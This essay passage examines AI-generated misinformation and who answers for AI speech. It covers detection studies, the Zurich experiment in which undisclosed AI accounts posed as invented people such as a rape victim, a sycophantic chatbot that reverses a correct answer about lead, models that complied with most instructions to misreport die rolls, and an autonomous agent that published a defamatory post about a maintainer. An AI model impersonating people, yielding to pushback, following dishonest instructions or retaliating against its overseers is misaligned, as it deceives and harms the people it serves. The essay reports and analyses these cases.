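The resident who reads the tap-water post may have no chance to ask questions. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish students an AI-written dialogue about exercise and mental health and asked them who had created it. Of the 33 who read an accurate dialogue, 69.7% recognised that AI was involved, compared with 48.5% of the 33 who read moderate pseudoscience, such as the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain".

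Rządeczka and colleagues suggest that precise language may sound mechanical while loose pseudoscience sounds human. This would be a problem for honest uses of AI, but the evidence is thin. Recognition rose again to 66.7% for a dialogue full of wild claims about electromagnetic fields from muscles, and differences this large would appear by chance about 31% of the time. Every dialogue came from the same AI model, so the study does not show how often students would mistake a human's text for a machine's. It does suggest that they judged content better than authorship. They rated the accurate dialogue much more credible than the others, and those who recognised the AI gave about the same ratings as those who did not.

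Artificial voices seem at least as difficult to detect. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 American listeners to mark anything that sounded artificial in 20 clips. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten were mixtures. The listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, compared with 3.6% of the genuine speech. When they combined the listeners' marks into a verdict on each clip, Erscoi and Kinnunen found that all five fully synthetic clips were classified as only partly synthetic.

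The 8.3% figure probably understates the listeners' ability to detect fakes. Someone who suspected an entire clip but flagged only one odd word would count as having missed nearly all of it. Listeners also rated the synthetic voices lower for quality, so they may have noticed a difference without flagging it. But they knew they were listening for fakes and could replay each clip as often as they liked, advantages most people don't have on the telephone. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges were right 72.8% of the time.

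Studies disagree on how well people can tell AI-generated faces from real ones. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people tested between August 2025 and January 2026 scored 85.2% on average. Each judged 20 portraits, a mix of real photographs and images from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews experiments in which viewers could not tell AI faces from photographs. In one of them, viewers judged White AI faces to be human more often than real faces, and those who made the most errors were the most confident. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) also finds that individuals often do little better than chance, and examines how members of a Reddit forum work together to detect AI-generated media.

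The choice of image generator may explain part of the conflict, since many earlier experiments used StyleGAN, which specialises in realistic faces. An operator can use whichever generator fools people best, or steal a real person's photograph, which Harris notes is common among bots. Viewers who correctly judge a stolen photograph to be authentic still do not know who runs the account.

### Detection software and false accusations

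Software does not reliably make up for these weaknesses. When nine AI models acted as judges in *Human or Machine?*, their accuracy averaged 45.3%, and the best reached 62.8%. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used two detectors to look for machine-written text in 223,775 comments. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognise comments from only one language model, GPT-4o, so an operator could evade it by using a different model. A developer can make detection easier by watermarking its model's text, but an operator can choose a model without a watermark.

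A text detector's error rate depends on which model wrote the text, how long the text is, and how suspicious it must look before the software flags it. Even a low error rate can harm many people if most authors are human. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 90% of AI authors and 2% of human authors, and that 100 of the 10,000 authors on a message board are AI systems. The detector would flag 90 AI systems and 198 humans, so 69% of the authors it flagged would be human.

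If 500 of the authors were AI systems, the same detector would catch 450 of them and wrongly flag 190 people, so 30% of the authors it flagged would be human. With the original 100 AI systems, keeping that share to 5% would require a detector that flags no more than about one in 2,100 human authors.

This example is also limited to one verdict per author. If the board tested every post separately, and the errors were independent, a person with 50 posts would have a 64% chance of at least one false accusation. Regular contributors, who have the most reputation to lose, would be at the greatest risk.

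### The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

Participants in most of these tests knew they might be dealing with a machine, but members of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, did not. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling anyone, although the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who makes them reconsider.

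The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the others to three groups. In the "generic" group, the models saw only the post. In the "personalised" group, they also received the author's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" group, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on earlier delta-winning comments.

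For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another AI model chose a winner in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. The researchers reviewed each comment for harmful content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for inferring personal details, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

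The review did not stop the accounts from inventing identities. The moderators later listed examples in an announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The model labelled 42.9% of the comments as containing a first-person claim to some identity and 64.7% as appealing to personal experience.

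Other counts of the comments are higher. The moderators put the total at about 1,700, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783.

In Harris's terms, these accounts were fake persons. They did not copy any actual counsellor or patient, but a moderator quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) argued that they broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

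The researchers revealed the experiment themselves. They wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. According to the draft, users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This field evidence suggests that artificial speakers can pass as human for months among people who argue as a hobby. But the claim comes from the researchers, and some members may have had suspicions they didn't voice. The forum's Rule 3 apparently discouraged accusing commenters of using AI, since the moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of their announcement.

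*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team tried to launch 34 accounts, and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. Reddit may have been reacting to how the new accounts behaved rather than to their prose. The other 13 were enough to continue the experiment. The team's accounts posed as invented people and collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

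The draft also reports that 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the community-aligned ones earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. These figures need caution. The study never appeared in a journal, and the team analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on because the others had disappeared by then, and those may differ from the posts that stayed. The team did not randomly assign human writers to reply under the same conditions. Each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others before anyone saw it, whereas the human baseline included ordinary comments of every quality. A delta shows that someone publicly conceded a point, but doesn't show whether they still believed it a week later. No one can tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the invented experiences.

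The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to advise against publication. They also objected that the researchers had replaced the values-based arguments in their approved plan with personalised ones, without consulting the ethics commission again. The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university initially held that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

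Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts, the commission promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The public did not learn who the researchers were. The draft has no names on it, the moderators agreed to withhold them, and the university cited privacy, as 404 Media reported. The visible punishment fell on disposable accounts and on the university, which cannot start again under a new name. Even that happened only because the researchers came forward, which a bottled-water seller would have no reason to do.

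## Whether an AI system can answer for what it says

After the Zurich experiment, Reddit could ban the accounts and the university could warn a researcher, but nobody thought of punishing the language models that wrote the comments. Whether a model could answer for its own words is easier to judge when nobody is fooled about who is speaking. Suppose a resident worried about lead asks a chatbot whether boiling tap water makes it safe. The chatbot wrongly says yes; boiling kills germs but leaves the lead behind. When the resident objects, the chatbot apologises and corrects itself. The resident then mentions that a neighbour, a plumber, boils his water for this reason, and the chatbot apologises again and returns to its first answer.

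A person who did this would owe the resident an explanation and would lose credibility. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has made any claims it could owe an explanation for.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that nothing a machine produces counts as testimony. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
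2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines do not assert anything, and their outputs alone give people no reason to believe anything.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people who make a claim commit themselves to defending it with reasons, accepting what follows from it, and acting accordingly. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper must also accept that it conducts electricity. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. The child says the words without understanding what they commit a speaker to.

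Chatbots can often work out what follows from a claim. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, but say that the ability diminishes when what follows is an action. They write that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured, but cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Their argument has to depend on responsibility, because the point about stopping is weak. Driverless cars stop at red lights, and a developer could connect a language model to such a car.

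Some philosophers reject Brandom's premise and define assertion by a rule, for instance that one must assert only what is true, or only what one knows. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, predict that current theories of assertion will prove parochial because they centre on humans. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reply that Cappelen and Dever neither develop a broader theory nor show that it would be better. Defining assertion by a rule may not avoid the problem. Moving pieces around a board is chess only if the rules of chess apply to the players, and someone would still have to explain what makes the rules of assertion apply to a chatbot.

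For the second premise, Sparrow and Flenady cite a near-consensus among philosophers and add their own reason. They argue that people can hold someone responsible only if they can imagine that person feeling remorse, and can tell remorse from, say, irritation at the consequences. People do this by reading faces and voices, which nobody could do with something that looks like a filing cabinet. This reason seems to rule out too much, because people hold a water company responsible even though it has no face. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that a company is made up of people who do have faces. They also don't need this reason, since their argument works on any view that denies responsibility to machines.

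### Why an instrument reading can still be evidence

The conclusion seems false for instruments. A lead meter takes no responsibility for its readings, yet a high reading is a good reason to stop drinking the water.

Sparrow and Flenady answer with another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that has learned to squawk "that is red" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer something from a photocell. But the listener is reasoning from the fact that the parrot squawked, and has to take responsibility for judging it reliable. When a person says "that is red", listeners can use the claim itself as a premise, and the speaker has to defend it.

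On this view, some human always vouches for a machine. The manufacturer or a regulator might do it, and people tend not to notice because it happened long before they picked up the meter. A user who has tested the meter on samples with a known lead content vouches for it herself. If it later gives her a wrong reading, "the machine said so" may excuse her mistake but does not justify her claim.

This reply makes the conclusion much weaker than it sounds. A machine's output is evidence for anyone who has good reason to think the machine reliable. Without such a reason it may be worthless, but local reductionists say much the same about a stranger's word. The main difference between a machine's output and a person's testimony is who must answer when the evidence misleads. Freiman describes a similar position held by Elizabeth Fricker. She calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony"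 but accepts that a passenger who discovers a machine is speaking can still have good grounds to believe them.

The chatbot in the boiling-water case fails even as an instrument. Its answer changed twice although the chemistry of lead stayed the same, so it mostly reflected what the resident had just said. A chatbot might be very accurate when people ask a neutral question once but much less accurate when they push back, so a user would need to know how accurate it is in both situations. Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources in *On trusting chatbots*, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, a 2026 master's thesis, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible testifier in the standard sense.

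According to Sparrow and Flenady, a person who vouches for a machine must be suitably qualified and must usually have some way of checking that it works. That person does not have to explain how it works, and it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. The community can later withdraw its acceptance, much as judges can overturn a precedent, so the gap is "only plastered over". Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they had no means of checking. This is a serious problem for general-purpose chatbots, because hardly anyone is qualified to vouch for answers on so many subjects.

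### Sanctions on the system and on its developer

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also deny that current chatbots assert, but their argument is closer to the earlier discussion of reputation. They set two requirements for being able to assert. The first is that the speaker's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning they are supposed to describe how things are. A model that has only learned to predict the next word fails this requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be probable. A model further trained to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may meet it.

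The second requirement is that those who deal with the speaker can sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that this involves three conditions: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, because developers use human ratings to train them. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail only the last condition.

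Butlin and Viebahn illustrate this with a thermometer that has a feedback button. When enough people press it to report a wrong reading, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its own record, but it would be odd to say that its users had punished it. Nothing can be bad for something without interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires consciousness, or caring about some property of oneself or one's surroundings.

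The resident could respond to the chatbot's answer by clicking a thumbs-down, which sends the developer a complaint that it may or may not use. If the developer retrains the model, the next person to ask may get a better answer, so retraining can have some of the effect of a sanction. But the model doesn't have to fear anything for this to happen, and the developer decides which behaviour to reward. If the developer's raters prefer agreeable answers, training could make the chatbot more likely to give in to the plumber.

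The developer loses revenue if enough users leave, and it loses a product if it withdraws the model. In both cases, the developer bears the loss L (the value of future credibility) in the toy calculation. Whether the model also loses anything depends on whether it has interests, and training or withdrawing it does not show whether it does.

The sanction requirement has difficulty with people who have almost nothing to lose. A dying man who names his attacker has little use for future credibility, but he is surely asserting something. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is still the kind of being that others can sanction. They also do not explain exactly what interests are. An AI agent that ran a shop for months, and lost customers whenever it misled them, would at least have a goal that dishonesty could frustrate. If pursuing a goal counted as caring about something, such an agent might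 meet the requirement without being conscious.

The chatbot's apology is, on Butlin and Viebahn's account, at best like the thermometer's recalibration. It was also a poor one, since it was undone the next time the chatbot was pressed. Sparrow and Flenady would say that nobody takes responsibility for the apology unless a person or company adopts it.

### AI-testimony and proto-assertion

Freiman agrees that chatbots lack intentions and are not responsible agents, but thinks that people who learn from them need a concept for this way of learning. Freiman proposes "AI-testimony", which has three conditions. First, the output must state a proposition or allow people to infer one. Second, an AI system must generate the output and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Third, receiving the output must feel similar to receiving testimony from a person, though the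 degree of similarity can vary.

Freiman's concept excludes a defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads, because no AI system generated it. It also excludes a text message from someone's brother that a phone reads aloud. But it includes the report of Helen, a virtual assistant that looked up how many Covid vaccine doses people had received and reported the figure. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, calls this way of adapting or inventing concepts to suit AI the "Revisionary Stance".

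Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge through AI-testimony also requires the statement to be true, but does not mention reliability. Read literally, it implies that the resident gained knowledge from the chatbot's second answer but not from the first or third, although the chatbot could just as easily have given either answer. Freiman may simply be taking reliability for granted. The words "I was wrong" in the apology could count as AI-testimony, since they state a proposition. But Freiman assigns responsibility for such statements to the many people and institutions behind the system, and leaves the question of how they should share it to future work.

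Williams and Bayne propose a middle position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions". Their example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but may not fully understand her words or care about her credibility. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are similar, though with different strengths and weaknesses.

Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots can switch between informing, asking questions and telling stories, and that they often defend or retract what they have said. They also cite evidence that models have states somewhat like beliefs. In two Llama models, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. Williams and Bayne do not count the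 self-calibrating thermometer as a proto-asserter because it has none of these features.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that speech acts come in degrees. They argue that asserting, promising and betting are things a speaker either does or does not do. But even if Williams and Bayne are right about proto-assertion, the resident still does not know whom to blame. Parents usually answer for what their toddlers do, and Williams and Bayne admit that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense. On their view, the chatbot's first apology looks like a partial version of a real retraction. The second apology counts against the chatbot, because people expect asserters not to contradict themselves a moment later.

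Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sets a higher standard. A speaker who asserts something in the ideal way has "discursive respect" for the listener, a disposition to consider the listener's goals and act on them. People owe this respect to conversational partners who have it for them. Almotahari argues that nobody owes it to current language models, so the models cannot have it and therefore cannot assert anything.

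Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued that an airport announcement works the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it, so it should count as an assertion in both cases. Almotahari suggests that a language model may instead transmit knowledge as a reliable clock does. But someone who already thinks users owe chatbots respect would reject Almotahari's premise.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the work of Jürgen Habermas to reach a similar conclusion. Chatbots adapt to what users write, but they do not reflect on the norms they act on and change course as a result, as a communicative agent would. This fits the boiling-water case, where the resident's objections changed the chatbot's answer but there is no sign that the chatbot weighed them.

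### Commitments to a particular person

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr thinks that assigning responsibility to the people behind a chatbot is not enough. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes an explanation to that friend, and not normally to the rest of the town. Promises work the same way. Löhr calls such obligations "directed" and argues that users cannot make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without attributing them to the chatbot itself.

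Löhr's main example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, because Alexa was only its go-between. But suppose Alexa agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no fault and remind the owner that the assistant makes mistakes while it learns. Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon or its engineers for this failure. He calls the result a "speech act responsibility gap", because a promise was broken and there is nobody to hold responsible for breaking it.

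Because of this gap, people must either broaden the concept of responsibility to cover some chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really speak. The second option would leave people without words for what chatbots do. Löhr prefers to broaden the concept.

There may be other options. People say that a cash machine refused to give them money without thinking that it made a decision. The philosopher Fintan Mallory proposes treating conversation with a chatbot as useful make-believe. Löhr also seems to understate Amazon's responsibility. Amazon chose to sell an assistant that would make mistakes in people's kitchens, and its customers can ask the company to justify that choice. Löhr accepts that Amazon would be liable for a defective product if the mistakes continued for months. Löhr's argument is weaker still for a chatbot that does not learn from its user, because the developer can test the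 same model that the user will get.

It is also hard to see what the resident would gain from Löhr's solution, because if the chatbot itself owes her an apology, it has already apologized twice.

Chatbots' promises have similar problems. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) studied promises that a chatbot has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a system that will not run again until the user writes. It tested models on 293 requests for later action. When the models lacked the necessary tool and had not been told so, four fairly small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses. A frontier model failed in only 4.4%, but it avoided failure by deferring and asking questions, and it did not use the tools it had in other versions of the test. A chatbot that promises to be more careful in future may also be unable to keep its promise,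 if nothing carries the correction into its next conversation.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether models understand that a promise is owed to a particular person, so that if an agent promises a colleague a report, only that colleague can release it from the promise. In simulated workplace chats, smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models took up a promise again when a bystander asked. They did better when they were given the rule about who can release a promise and a record of each promise's current status, and an agent could keep such a record itself. Developers can therefore make agents better at tracking what they have promised and to whom, but this would not give an agent anything to lose by breaking a promise.

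### Posting a chatbot's words as one's own

Readers often encounter a chatbot's words because a person has posted them. In the LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that people should not present such text as if someone had written it. TsviBT wants people to stake some of their reputation on what they assert in public, so that others can track how reliable they are on different subjects. Readers also need to be able to ask follow-up questions and trace a claim to its origin. For example, if Bob and Carol both accuse Alice but are both relying on Eve, there is only one witness.

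Someone who posts a chatbot's answer about lead, and then dismisses a mistake in it as mere AI output, is trying to withdraw their backing for the answer after it has proved wrong. TsviBT adds that even if AI systems turn out to have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

One commenter replied that this depends on the kind of text. If someone posted a 2,000-digit number that disproved the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, it would not matter whether an AI system had found it, because others could easily check it. But a collection of Vietnam veterans' memories would be worthless if a model had written them. By the same reasoning, finding out that a chatbot wrote the text would discredit a claim about a daughter's blood test, but not necessarily a claim about whether boiling removes lead, which readers can check in other ways.

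Another commenter argued that people who pass off a model's text as their own take responsibility for words they may barely have read, and that hiring a human ghostwriter raises nearly the same problem. This argument supports TsviBT's rule without relying on any theory of machine minds. It also suggests an exception for people who check a text carefully and sign it, since they have staked their reputation on it. TsviBT thinks anyone who has checked the material that thoroughly could write something better themselves. That seems too optimistic about people who know their subject but struggle to write, or who are writing in a second language.

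Critics also objected to TsviBT's claim that the text has no investigating mind behind it, pointing out that GPT-5 could look things up, run code and correct itself. TsviBT answered that "investigation" here meant the kind that produces new concepts. This part of the essay depends on what models could do in 2025 and has aged less well than the part about reputation.

Cross-examination works partly because witnesses have to give consistent answers. Readers can question a chatbot much more easily than they can question a dead author, but when the resident cross-examined the chatbot, it agreed with her each time.

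TsviBT would presumably give the chatbot's apology no weight, because the chatbot had no reputation at stake. If the resident had posted the first answer on the town's message board, she would owe her neighbours an apology.

### What the apology is worth

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) say that a chatbot's apologies are harder to defend than its assertions. They contrast the recorded apology that a bank plays to callers on hold with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a "categorical" apology, in which the speaker accepts blame, feels regret and commits to doing better. Chatbots' apologies can sound categorical, but they think these apologies carry no more weight than the bank's recording.

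In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and added that the user's trust was important to it. It apologised without establishing what the mistake was or whether there had been one.

Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that people can usefully pretend that chatbots make assertions. They compare this to finding part of the night sky by looking for Orion's belt, which directs people to the right stars without requiring them to believe in a giant hunter. Similarly, pretending that a chatbot has told them something can lead people to facts about the world, but pretending that it is sorry normally leads only to more pretence about the chatbot.

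They do allow that apologies could become informative if chatbots apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when they had been right. But in the boiling-water case, the chatbot's second apology was for the only correct answer it had given, so the resident could learn from it only that she had objected.

A developer could improve on this without settling whether machines feel remorse. It could train the chatbot to stand by correct answers, say what evidence changed its answer, and carry corrections into later conversations. The chatbot would then be a more reliable source, but it still could not pay for a child's blood test. There is also some risk that apologies protect the developer. Magnus and colleagues cite research suggesting that apologies help keep customers' trust after a chatbot fails, and an automatic apology requires almost nothing of the developer.

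If the resident's family had drunk boiled water for a month because of the chatbot's answer, they would want someone to explain what went wrong and perhaps to compensate them. Most of these philosophers would direct them to the people or companies behind the chatbot. Löhr would let them hold the chatbot responsible as well, but it has no money and no evident interest in being believed. Until that changes, holding someone accountable means finding a human or an organisation that can give reasons and face consequences. The family at least knows which company runs the chatbot, but readers of the anonymous tap-water post do not know whom to ask, and deciding whether its author can make assertions would not help them find out.

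## Who answers for an AI system's words

When a water company's spokeswoman tells reporters that the supply is safe, the company has said so. She may know nothing about lead, and may even doubt the statement, but if it turns out to be false the town will blame the company. This is called proxy assertion, in which one party speaks on behalf of another, the principal, who takes on the commitment. It works because the company has authorised her to speak, the reporters know this, and the statement falls within her job. If she remarked over lunch that the mayor takes bribes, she would not be speaking for the company, because that is outside her job.

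Several philosophers treat an AI system as this kind of proxy, which lets them look for someone responsible without deciding whether the system itself asserts anything. Löhr, who disagrees, quotes Philip Nickel's view that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all", and Green and Michel's view that such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. But a spokeswoman speaks for the company that hired her rather than the college that trained her, and the engineers likewise seem the wrong choice for the tap-water account. They have probably never heard of the town, while the bottled-water seller decided that the system should post there.

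Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple voice assistants, though he thinks ordering goods through one is much like clicking a button on a website. He objects to applying the account to systems that keep learning from their owners, like the imaginary Alexa 2.0. He also separates cases where nobody is responsible from cases where someone is but nobody knows who. The tap-water account is the second kind, so a better theory of responsibility would not help the town find the seller.

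A human proxy also has a reputation to protect. She can refuse to lie, resign, or tell a reporter what the company asked her to say. A principal who wants a lie told has to find somebody willing and rely on them to keep quiet. An operator who uses an AI system may not have to do either.

### From approved wording to a bare goal

Suppose the seller reads a draft saying that the town's water contains 40 parts per billion of lead, and clicks "post". The seller has then asserted that claim, just as the mayor asserts what she reads out from her aide's speech. The seller could say "I never checked the figure", but that would only admit carelessness, not show that somebody else made the claim.

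Now suppose the seller tells the system to post every day about lead in the local water, and never reads the results. The seller did not choose the figure, but chose a subject on which almost any post would make factual claims, and publishes those claims through an account they control. A newspaper is in a similar position when it prints a columnist whose work nobody edits. The seller seems to have vouched for the posts in general, but it is less clear that they have asserted each one. In this case the seller can also say, perhaps truthfully, that they expected the posts to be accurate.

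In a third version, the seller only tells the system to increase sales of bottled water. The system finds that frightened parents buy more of it, and invents the figure. It would be a stretch to say that the seller asserted anything about lead, since the seller may never have thought about it. But the seller deployed the system, profits from what it wrote and could have stopped it. Operators can be accountable for statements they did not make, just as a man who lets his dog loose in a playground owes the parents an explanation if it bites a child.

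Each step makes it harder to prove that the seller lied. In the first version, the approved draft is strong evidence. In the second, the instruction shows that the seller was interested in lead, but not that the seller wanted falsehoods about it. In the third, any honest shopkeeper might give the same instruction. A seller who wanted the lie told could deliberately choose the vaguest instruction, and someone who later read it in full might be unable to tell this seller from a careless one.

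The operator's later conduct can remove some of this doubt. If a neighbour points out the false figure and the seller leaves the post up, the seller has in effect adopted the figure, whatever the original instruction was.

### Delegating a dishonest report

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people take advantage of vague instructions. They used a standard task for measuring dishonesty, in which participants privately observed ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one US cent per point reported. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes got 60.

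In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them under one of three kinds of instruction.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Honest participants (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% (90–98) |
| A machine following rules | Specify which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% (67–81) |
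| A machine trained on examples | Choose a dataset with honest reports, some inflated reports, or all sixes | about 50% (43–60) |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% (8–19) |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

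The drop from 75% to 15% fits the idea that people cheat more when they do not have to spell out the lie. The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, because participants who wrote rules had to state each false report explicitly. Merely having a machine in between may therefore make people less honest. The exact percentages are harder to compare, because the dial had five settings between its two ends, which offered more ways to be slightly dishonest than the datasets did. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they analysed the reported numbers instead.

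The experiment probably understates an operator's motive to keep instructions vague. Participants who saw the rolls in private had little to fear from exposure, so they were mainly protecting their opinion of themselves, whereas an operator might also fear a lawsuit. The experiment probably also overstates how willing operators would be to cause harm, since people who would cheat for 25 cents when nobody gets hurt might hesitate to frighten a town about its water.

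In the third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Participants said that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans.

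Human agents, however, followed instructions to cheat much less often than the models did. The researchers recruited 975 people to act on the instructions and paid them for complying, but many still reported honestly when told to cheat as much as possible. Llama 3.3 followed 79% of such instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98%. In a later task, participants declared earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. There, the models complied with only about 60% of requests for total evasion. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

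In the die task, about 15 in every 100 instructions asked for complete dishonesty. At these rates, machines would carry out about 14 of the 15, and human agents between four and six. Human reluctance therefore prevents a good deal of dishonesty without anyone having to detect or punish it, and delegating to a machine removes much of this protection.

The models in the study are now old, and their successors may behave differently. Warnings reduced compliance, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instruction. This is a poor place for a safeguard if the user wants the lie. On the other hand, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The participant's hint about earning a bit more can still be read because it was written down. However, anyone who wants to see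 such instructions must first identify the operator.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a minor performance improvement to the library. Willison (2026) writes in *12th February 2026* that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on its own over long periods. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

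The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, said Shambaugh had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026) calls it a 1,100-word defamatory rant. He plotted the account's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously, although the pattern could not show whether a person had told the agent to retaliate. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

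The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. Shambaugh reproduced much of the statement in another post, which the AI Incident Database copied as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and claimed to have given it little further guidance. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally.

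This is close to the third version of the bottled-water case, in which the seller specified only a goal. The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts this denial but is presumably missing a "not". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand while pretending to be an agent. He pointed out that the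 operator could have made up the whole account, including the personality file.

Even a genuine file would leave some doubt about what the operator wanted, because it included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Instructions are the main evidence of what an operator wanted, and so of where a case falls on the scale from approved wording to a bare goal, but here the agent may have written some of them itself.

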